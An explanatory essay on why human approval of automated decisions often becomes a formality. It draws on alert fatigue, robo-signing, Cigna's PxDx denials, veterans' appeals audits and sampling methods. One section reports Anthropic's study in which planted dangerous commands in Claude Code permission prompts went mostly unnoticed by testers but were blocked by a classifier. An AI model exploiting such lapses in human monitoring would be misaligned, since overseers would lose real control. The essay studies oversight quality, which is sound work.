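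Fatigue can lead people to disagree with the software, as when a doctor overrides an alert, or to agree with it too easily, as when a benefits reviewer has automation bias. Either can happen because a tired person tends to choose whatever makes the prompt go away.

High override rates alone do not show that doctors miss real dangers. The same review describes a medical center where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. The center later checked the alerts and classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. A doctor there who overrode 92% of her alerts might have been right every time. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it. The new version produced 75% fewer alerts and had better acceptance among doctors. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known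 exception or a justified clinical decision.

How often doctors override alerts can depend heavily on what the alerts say. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings, far below the usual rate. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% otherwise. This difference looks more like judgment about the patient than reflexive dismissal, although it doesn't show that the judgment was medically right.

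There is also some direct evidence of fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another review, cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. According to the review, the study can't show that the extra alerts caused the difference, because it relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared the nurses at only one point in time. Wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients and busier staff.

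### Anthropic's planted commands

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers have to know which cases are wrong, and they can arrange this by planting an error. The AI company Anthropic did this in a study of Claude Code, its coding agent, and published the results in August 2026. The agent can run commands on a programmer's computer, including ones that delete files, and in its manual mode it asks for permission before it acts.

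Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

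Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the unsafe command. Anthropic's automated classifier, a program that judges whether a command is safe to run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had blocked. The testers' detection rate fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

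The study can't separate fatigue, the most obvious explanation for the fall, from other causes. A tester who saw the command after 50 harmless prompts had also learned that dangerous prompts were rare and that the agent usually behaved well. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how late the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got through many prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

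There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general human detection rate. Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to support making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, and real developers might be more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone is careful occasionally. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often people or the classifier wrongly flag safe ones. Still, the difficulty of the task can't easily explain why most testers missed a clearly dangerous command in plain view.

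Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so careful users might approve nearly as many. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that the form of the request matters. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms that users can compare with what they want, and plans probably interrupt them less often than individual commands do. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

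### Hurried and careful review compared

The example agency can use its 3,600 minutes to review 300 random cases carefully or to look at all 5,000 for 43 seconds each. Suppose careful reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the cases they review, hurried reviewers catch 15%, and both have a false-alarm rate of 3%. These rates are invented, although 15% is close to Anthropic's result.

| Per working day | Careful review of 300 random cases | 43-second look at all 5,000 |
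|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations seen | 6 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 3.6 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 96.4 | 85 |
| Correct recommendations stopped | about 9 | 147 |

The hurried look catches about four times as many errors because reviewers see nearly 17 times as many cases, though they catch only a quarter as large a share of the errors in them. The break-even detection rate is the careful rate multiplied by the share of cases that careful reviewers can read: 60% × 300/5,000 = 3.6%. Above that rate, the hurried look catches more errors, whatever share of the recommendations is wrong. The 5% detection rate that Anthropic measured late in a session would still be above the break-even rate.

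But Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command in the prompt. At the example agency, a recommendation to stop a payment may look reasonable until someone opens the file and finds the recipient's medical certificate. A reviewer with 43 seconds can't catch that kind of error, however alert she is. If most errors are of that kind, hurried reviewers could easily catch fewer than 3.6% of wrong recommendations.

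Compared with careful review, the hurried look also stops about 12 more correct cases for each additional error it catches. Those delays may be well worth it if they prevent a wrong recommendation from ending someone's payments, but they are harder to justify if they hold up money that people need. Someone must also sort out the 162 stopped cases. At 12 minutes each, that would take 1,944 minutes, more than half of the day's reviewing time, and leave about 20 seconds for each first look.

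An agency that cares only about the number of errors caught might reasonably choose the hurried look, but hurrying does more harm to the other purposes of review. The 85 wrong recommendations that get through each day would all carry an official's approval, so a recipient who later complained would have to dispute a decision that a person had apparently reviewed. The agency would also learn less from the errors it caught, because a hurried reviewer usually knows only that something looked odd, while a careful one has read the file and can often explain what went wrong, so that the agency can look for the same fault in other cases.

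## Sign-off: what an approval shows about the person who gave it

A recipient who challenges one of the example agency's wrong decisions will probably be told, correctly, that an official approved it. But people usually take that approval to prove two separate things: that the official had the authority to approve the recommendation, and that she knew what it was based on.

A signature is good evidence of authority but much weaker evidence of knowledge. Contract law generally holds people to agreements they signed without reading, because what matters is that they agreed to be bound. The agency's approval log might list a case number, a name, an outcome and a time, so an official who studied the file and one who clicked at once would leave the same kind of entry. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, make this point about software companies, where the record of an approval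 looks the same whether the reviewer read the code or only saw that the automated tests had passed.

The approval times in the log can sometimes show that an official did not know the basis of a decision, but not that she did. If she approved 40 files in one minute, she can't have read them. If 12 minutes passed between two approvals, she may have been reading the second file or doing something else.

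### Robo-signing

In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. It can win without a trial if there is no real dispute about the facts. It usually establishes them with an affidavit, in which an employee swears from personal knowledge that the borrower has defaulted and owes a certain sum. The judge relies on that employee's knowledge instead of hearing witnesses.

After the housing market collapsed, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle defaults, needed these affidavits in huge numbers. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document-signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. If he had done nothing else for eight hours a day, he would have had about a minute for each. In June 2010, a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, questioned him under oath. Stephan acknowledged that he signed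 affidavits without reading all of them or checking the attached exhibits, and that he did not sign in front of the notary who certified his signature.

The Maine court set aside the judgment against Bradbury. That autumn GMAC and several large banks suspended foreclosures in many states, as other employees gave similar testimony. Although people signed the documents, the practice became known as robo-signing.

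In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money was for borrower relief, such as smaller loan balances. The servicers also had to base affidavits on a real review of their records. They had to employ enough people, give them reasonable time to prepare and check the documents, and stop paying volume incentives that encouraged undue haste.

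Most of the debts appear to have been real, even though the oaths were false. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But they also found foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a trial loan modification. Someone who read the file might have caught these. A judge could not tell them from the rest by the affidavits, because employees had sworn to all of them in the same way.

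### Cigna's PxDx

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test for bone pain that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. In March 2023 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

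Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to compare the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna automatically paid claims whose pair of codes was on its approved list and sent the rest to medical directors in batches for denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

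Cigna replied that the reporting had badly misdescribed PxDx, a routine payment check. It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the check happens after treatment, so patients don't go without care. By its account, it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, and the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. A doctor can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the bill, and doctors in Cigna's network should not charge the patient for a denied claim. Cigna also said that the software only matches codes and involves no AI. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* also reports Cigna's claim that physicians review the mismatched claims individually and receive no more than 50 at a time.

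Much of this is a reasonable defense of the software. A doctor adds little if the only question is whether two codes match, and former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. But then it is unclear why a doctor should sign the denials. Cigna says it largely copied Medicare's process, but according to ProPublica, Medicare's system automatically blocks wrongly coded claims and doesn't reject any on medical grounds. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a doctor's name and gave a medical reason, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it for such a reason. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

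Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx summarized their positions for the court. The company says that medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. But an internal scorecard credited the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Even if she had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. That might be enough to compare two codes with a familiar policy, but not to read a patient's records. ProPublica says that Cigna did not respond to its detailed questions about the scorecard.

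### The lawsuit against Cigna

Two Cigna members sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its health plans promised a decision by a medical director and that medical directors had made the decisions, using the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), finding that the plans' plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide even if "a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order is not a finding that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

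The plaintiffs also lost much of their case. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Drozd also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's summary, the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required it to cover those bills. Their complaint about how Cigna had made its decisions survived. The foreclosure cases had a similar split, since an affidavit could be false even when the borrower owed the money.

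The case is still open. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). They have argued that a class action fits because Cigna put everyone through one process with no individual decision by a physician. Cigna answers that the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim. The judge will therefore have to consider how individual the denials were before any trial begins. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) names two remaining plaintiffs and gives a trial date of November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

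### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that signatures like these can become empty even when everyone follows the procedure. In their terms, a person has *authority* over a decision if the organization recognizes her as the one who makes it. She has *capacity* if, in the time available, she can work out what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong, well enough to answer for it. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity for it.

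Their argument depends on five conditions:

1. Software can produce decisions faster than any fixed number of people can check them.
2. Each decision needs a recorded human approval.
3. Nobody is responsible for a batch of decisions as a whole.
4. The organization's pressures favor output over careful checking.
5. The organization assigns authority one decision at a time.

If reviewers have no more decisions to approve in a day than they can properly check, each approval can rest on knowledge of the case. As the number of decisions grows, the time for each one shrinks. Beyond some multiple of the number they can properly check, reviewers no longer have the minimum time they need to understand a case, and they rely on substitutes such as a passed test. Better tools or training may raise that limit, but if the number reviewers can properly check stays fixed, the software can still produce enough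 decisions to exceed it.

Romanchuk and Bondar don't measure τ, and say their argument requires only that it exists. A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose that a proper review takes T minutes, that nobody can understand a case in less than m minutes, and that reviewers divide their time evenly. Each case then gets T × H/G minutes. That falls below m when G/H exceeds T/m, so τ = T/m. At the example agency, T is 12 minutes. If m were four minutes, τ would be 3, and approvals would become empty above 900 recommendations a day, far fewer than the agency's 5,000. To apply the argument to a real office, someone would have to find out how short a review can be and still work.

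The paper has no data that could settle this. Its examples are short pieces of illustrative code, and it says the conclusion follows from the assumptions without empirical validation. That may be fair for the conclusion itself, but the paper also claims that review collapses at the threshold instead of getting gradually worse. The available evidence suggests a more gradual decline. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on a smaller share of code changes as their load grew, but they didn't stop. Averages could hide some reviewers who gave up, but the study's findings can be explained without a sudden collapse.

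Reviewers also don't have to divide their time evenly. If the example agency's staff read 300 files properly and approved the rest without reading them, someone would have both authority and knowledge for 300 decisions a day. The vacuum, in which nobody has both, would be limited to the other 4,700.

The third condition may fail too, because someone often understands the rule behind a batch. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. According to ProPublica, a company presentation estimated that Cigna would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. The officials who approved the change had authority over the rule and a good idea of its effects. They knew nothing about the individual patients, but they were arguably better placed to answer for the denials than the doctors who signed them.

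Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong, and they exclude reversible or low-stakes ones. The claim clearly covers a completed foreclosure sale. It may not cover an insurer's refusal to pay for a vitamin D test, since the insurer can pay later. The exclusion leaves out many of the decisions that institutions automate first. The boundary is also hard to draw, because a refusal that an insurer could easily reverse is final for a patient who never appeals.

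### Whether extra automated checks make matters worse

When an approved change causes trouble, software companies often add automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this widens the gap between approval and understanding. A reviewer with little time relies on whatever is quickest to read, and test results are quicker to read than code, so she looks at the code less as tests multiply. Over time her colleagues come to expect this, and their ability to review code properly declines even if they have as much time as before.

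The first part is plausible and fits what happened at He and colleagues' company, where AI reviews spread as human comments became rarer. But the number of changes was also growing, so the AI reviews may not have caused the decline. The paper gives no evidence for the longer-term loss of ability.

Even if the mechanism is real, it worsens only the approvers' understanding of what they sign. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that tests improve the correctness of what they cover. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, an automated classifier blocked far more of the dangerous ones than human testers did. An organization that relied on such a classifier might let far fewer errors through while its approvers understood less and less. Most of the people affected would be better off, as long as nobody later treated the approvals as evidence of human judgment.

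### The moral crumple zone

An inquiry into a bad decision can always find the name of the person who approved it in the log, even if that person understood nothing about it. That person may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), calls a *moral crumple zone*: someone who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system she had little control over, which protects the system and the organization behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

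One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. An approval log can mislead investigators in the same way if they treat the record of a click as proof that someone reviewed the decision.

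A later case shows how hard it can be to assign blame fairly. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Crash investigators found that the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and not guarding against the inattention that comes with monitoring a machine. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Although she was partly to blame, Elish's idea could still apply, because it requires only that a person bear more of the blame than her control over the outcome justifies.

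The signature cases provide mixed support for Elish. The mortgage servicers, not the employees who signed, paid the $25 billion, and the plaintiffs in California are suing Cigna, not its doctors. Lorraine Brown, who received the best-known prison sentence of the robo-signing scandal, five years, was president of the document company DocX and had organized the signing of more than a million fraudulent documents. People seeking compensation have good reason to pursue the company, because it has the money. A signer is probably more exposed in a criminal or disciplinary case, which usually requires an individual to accuse. The captain of the USS John McCain, whom the Navy charged after the ship's confusing steering system contributed to a collision, fits Elish's description better than Stephan does.

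### Legal tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions such as explicit consent, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization could try to escape the rule by having an employee click to approve each decision. To prevent this, European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and found that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's highest court held in the SCHUFA case that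 a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the outcome, and ministers can define the phrase further by regulation. The Act also makes it easier to decide without a person, except where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. An organization that makes solely automated decisions must tell people about them, let people contest them and provide human intervention on request. A benefits office therefore has less reason to pretend that someone reviewed every case.

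Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many that decide on benefits or credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to override them. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how companies should meet the requirement or how it will be enforced.

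Some US states have rules specifically for insurance denials. The California law in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. A 2024 amendment bars AI tools from making that decision and requires the professional to consider the patient's history and individual circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law goes further, requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

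| Rule | What the person must have or do | What this implies about time |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with its guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision; consider all relevant data | Enough to consider the data |
| UK Act of 2025 | Be meaningfully involved | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support; ability to override | Unclear |
| California | Medical license and competence; consider the patient's history and circumstances | Enough to consider them |
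| Arizona | Individual review and independent medical judgment | Enough for a review of each case |

None of these rules limits the number of cases per reviewer. Crootof and colleagues say an official needs four things before she can fairly be held responsible: power, judgment, information and time. The legal tests cover power and judgment well and information to some extent, but any requirement for enough time has to be inferred. An official at the example agency could have full authority and excellent training and still have 43 seconds for each case.

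Courts and regulators can draw the inference when the numbers are extreme, as Judge Drozd did with 1.2 seconds. He gave no indication in his order of whether ten seconds, 43 seconds or four minutes would be enough. An organization also has little reason to collect figures that might show its reviews are too short. The mortgage settlement dealt with volume more directly than any of these laws by requiring servicers to give their signers reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but a regulator can start by dividing hours worked by documents signed, which at GMAC would have given about one minute per document.

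## Sampling audits: what checking some decisions can establish

Dividing hours worked by documents signed can expose an impossible workload, but finding out how many decisions were wrong requires reviewing them properly. The example agency's staff can do that for only 300 of its 5,000 recommendations a day, but if the agency picks those 300 at random, it can use them to estimate the error rate among all 5,000. Factories and financial auditors used this method long before software made recommendations.

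### From inspecting everything to testing the process

By the 1920s, the factories that supplied the Bell telephone companies made so many parts that inspecting every one was slow and expensive. Some tests, such as blowing a fuse, also destroyed the part. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a cheaper method, which engineers call acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a random sample from each batch and counts the defective items. The factory ships the batch if the count is no higher than a set limit; otherwise, inspectors check the whole batch.

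Sampling can lead to two kinds of error. The *producer's risk* is the chance that a good batch fails, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance that a bad batch passes. A stricter limit on defects in the sample lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's, and only a larger sample can lower both. Dodge and Romig typically held the consumer's risk at 10% and looked for the plan that required the least total inspection.

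The example agency could treat each day's 5,000 recommendations as a batch. Suppose it wants to pass a batch with 2% errors and stop one with 5%. It samples 300 cases and stops the batch if ten or more are wrong. If the reviewers find every error in the sample, the agency will stop a batch with 2% errors about 8% of the time and pass one with 5% errors about 6% of the time.

Those risks look reasonable, but the agency has too few reviewers to follow up on failed batches. Its ten reviewers would need nearly 16 working days to read the other 4,700 cases in a failed batch. Even if the software's error rate never rose above 2%, a batch would fail by chance about once every 13 working days, so the false alarms alone would take more time than the reviewers have.

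A bad sample is more useful to the agency as a reason to examine the software. Dodge and Romig's colleague Walter Shewhart had already devised a tool for this, the control chart, which compares each day's result with the range expected from chance. With the usual limit of three standard deviations, the agency would investigate whenever it found 14 or more errors among the 300 cases. At a steady 2% error rate, that would happen less than once a year. If the rate doubled to 4%, it would happen about one day in three, so the agency would probably notice within a week.

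Company auditors went through a similar change. An auditor could check every entry in the books of a small business, but not those of a railway or a bank. Auditors therefore began checking samples and testing companies' internal controls, such as a rule that a second employee must approve each payment. To test that rule, an auditor can redo the check on a sample of payments instead of just looking for the second signature. The same test would show whether the example agency's sign-offs stop any errors.

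### What 300 random cases can show

If the true error rate is *p* and the agency samples *n* cases at random, its estimate will fall within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) of the truth 95% of the time. For a 2% error rate and 300 cases, this margin is 1.6 percentage points. On a day with 100 wrong recommendations, the agency could easily estimate from 20 to 180. Over twenty days it would sample 6,000 cases, and the margin would shrink to about 0.35 points.

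The total number of recommendations hardly affects this margin. If the software produced 500,000 recommendations a day, a random sample of 300 would measure the error rate about as well as it does now. Sampling is therefore one of the few forms of human checking that don't need more staff as volume grows. The agency could sample 75 cases a day, using a quarter of its reviewing time, and know the error rate to within about 0.7 points after twenty days.

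But sampling corrects very little, since careful reviewers of 300 random cases stop only three or four of the day's 100 wrong recommendations.

A sample with no errors also gives only a rough upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is (1−*p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 300 correct cases are still compatible with about 50 wrong recommendations a day. By the same standard, the agency would need about 3,000 correct cases in a row, or ten days of samples, to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

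A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 1% of recipients, about 50 a day, have a kind of income record that the software often misreads, and that 20% of the recommendations for them are wrong. The audit would include about three of these cases a day, and on half the days it would find no errors among them. If the error rate for everyone else stayed at 2%, the overall rate would be 2.18%, which the agency couldn't distinguish from 2% even after twenty days.

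The agency could deliberately sample 30 of these cases a day and adjust for their extra weight when it calculates the overall rate. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* lists this method, called stratified sampling, among the options for US agencies, alongside random sampling, targeted selection and review of every case. But the agency has to know which group to sample. A fault that affects people with nothing obvious in common may show up only as a few odd cases in a random sample.

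Unlike a sampling audit, software can check every draft decision. According to The Regulatory Review, the US Social Security Administration has a tool that flags more than 30 types of possible error before a judge issues a decision. The agency would still need people to audit a random sample to find types of error that nobody programmed the tool to flag.

### When the auditors miss errors

This arithmetic assumes that auditors recognize every error they review. If the example agency's reviewers detect only 60% of errors and never object to a correct case, they will report an error rate of 1.2% instead of the true 2%.

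A larger sample won't fix that, because it narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate. After twenty days, the agency would report 1.2% with a margin of about 0.3 percentage points, a range that excludes the true rate.

False alarms push the other way. If the same reviewers also mark 3% of correct recommendations as wrong, the audit will report about 4.1%. An agency that knows both rates can work back to the truth:

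true error rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (4.14 − 3) / (60 − 3), or 2%. The agency could learn the two rates by planting known errors in the sample, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It could also have people who aren't responsible for the agency's performance re-examine some of the audited cases.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

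For years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals audited a sound sample of its decisions but used a poor measure. The Board hears veterans' appeals of benefits decisions, mostly about disability. When the staff attorneys who checked its drafts found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The program was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back.

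For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus tested the program in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Because the Board picked the 5–10% of drafts at random, the reviewed cases should have been similar to the others before review, so the researchers could attribute any later difference to the review. They found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back.

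Ames had run the Board's quality review office. He says in *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that he had found it increasingly hard to believe the work was helping veterans.

The attorneys also graded leniently. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by Ho and Marcus, reports that the attorneys found inadequate reasoning at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court still reversed or sent back about three-quarters of them.

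As with the immigration appeals that reached Judge Posner's court, this is not an error rate for all of the Board's decisions. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) warns that appeals can give a misleading sample of an agency's work. The court may also send a case back because the Board's judge explained the decision badly, without deciding whether the veteran should have won. But neither point explains why the reviewed decisions did no better than the unreviewed ones, since veterans could appeal both to the same court.

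The researchers concluded that the program probably failed by design. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported, so the Board had a reason to want few errors found. Ames and colleagues argue in their 2020 article, based on interviews and internal documents, that the Board used the program to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy. The lenient standard also limited how much the reviews could help. If the attorneys objected to at most 9% of the drafts they read, their memos could improve no more than that share, even if judges accepted every correction.

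Congress could also learn little from the accuracy rate about the effects of higher volume. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018. A judge told the researchers that he was signing decisions he would never have signed in earlier years, and that he could either have integrity or stay employed.

An audit may have good reason to count only clear errors. Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, examined a Social Security audit whose reviewers did this. He reasoned that a mistake about someone close to the legal definition of disability does less harm than refusing someone who plainly can't work. Mistakes in borderline cases are also harder to detect, because reasonable reviewers may disagree about the answer. An agency with few reviewers might sensibly concentrate on clear errors, but then it shouldn't present the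 share of decisions without a clear error as the share that are right.

The definition of an error had affected the Board's accuracy figure before. In 2002 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Board was *understating* its accuracy because it counted faults, such as formatting errors, that would never lead the court to send a case back.

Elizabeth Curda, a GAO director, described many of the same weaknesses to Congress two decades later in *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (2023). The Board sampled about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate a year's accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. But its reviewers looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable", and the team's chief and most of its members had to agree on each one. The Board reported 91.9% accuracy in fiscal 2022 for appeals under its newer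 procedure. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back, at least in part, more than 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

Board officials told GAO that the court has wide latitude to find an explanation inadequate. That could account for part of the gap. But the Board had not analyzed why the court sent decisions back, and it didn't track whether judges corrected the errors its own reviewers found. It had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. According to GAO, the Board has since worked on monthly reports that would show judges which of their decisions the court sent back.

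### Letting audits decide how much to automate

An institution can also use audits to decide how much its software may do without a person. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a way to do this for payment fraud. A model gives each transaction a fraud score. The payment company could automatically approve low-scoring transactions and block high-scoring ones, and have analysts review those in between. Under Deng's framework, the company may automate decisions on a group of transactions only if recent audits show that errors in that group are rare enough; otherwise, analysts review the group.

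The company randomly audits a fixed share of transactions, including ones the software would have handled alone, and waits for the outcomes. For each possible score threshold, it calculates the highest error rate plausible given the audit results, then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. The software may act on its own up to the widest threshold for which this total is below the company's limit.

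By one day in a dataset of online payments, for example, the company had audited 6,643 low-scoring transactions and found 85 cases of fraud, or 1.3%. Under the framework, the highest plausible rate was 1.9%, just below the limit of 2%. The software approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions under the framework. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the automatic approvals, for a total of 798 transactions, or about 24%. Later data showed that 41 of the 2,777 automatic approvals, or 1.5%, were fraudulent.

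Deng tested the framework on three historical datasets. The error limit for approvals was 2% for online payments and bitcoin transactions, and 0.1% for European card payments.

| | Online payments | European card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions the software handled | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Transactions a person reviewed, audits included | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |

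Each column adds up to more than 100% because people also audited some of the transactions that the software handled. Average fraud among the automatic approvals stayed below the limit in all three datasets. The evidence justified automatic blocking only for the bitcoin transactions.

Auditing more decisions can reduce the total number that people have to review. In the online payments data, people reviewed 27.0% of transactions at a 5% audit rate, because the company had too little evidence to automate as much as it could. At a 10% audit rate, people reviewed 23.2%. At 30%, they reviewed 37.6%, mostly because of the audits themselves.

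These results come from simulated audits of old data with known correct answers. No analyst reviewed the cases, so the study didn't measure how many errors human auditors would miss. If real auditors detected only 60% of fraud, a company that believed its error rate was below 2% could have a true rate of about 3.3%. An institution that audited as leniently as the Board of Veterans' Appeals could therefore justify a lot of automation that it shouldn't have allowed.

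### The drift assumption

Audits describe past decisions, but the company needs to know whether its software is safe to use today. Deng shows that no amount of past evidence can guarantee this without an assumption about how quickly errors can increase. Two companies could have identical scores and audit results up to this morning, yet the transactions their software approves today could all be legitimate at one company and all fraudulent at the other. Until today's outcomes arrive, both companies have the same evidence, so any rule based on it would give them the same answer.

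The framework therefore assumes a maximum rate of drift, *L*, so today's error rate can exceed the average in the audited period by at most *L* times the average age of the evidence. The company has to choose *L* before it looks at the audit errors.

The example agency could apply a simplified version. Suppose it finds a 2% error rate in 6,000 cases over twenty days and will accept at most 2.5%. A conventional upper bound on the measured rate is about 2.3%, which leaves 0.2 percentage points for drift. The evidence is nine and a half days old on average, so the agency can allow for an increase of about 0.02 points a day, or one more wrong recommendation each day than the day before. If errors might rise faster, the agency needs fresher evidence, but a shorter audit period would include fewer cases and so have a wider margin of error.

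Deng's main results assume no drift at all. Automation falls quickly once the company allows for some:

| Maximum drift per period, as a share of the error limit | Online payments | European card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

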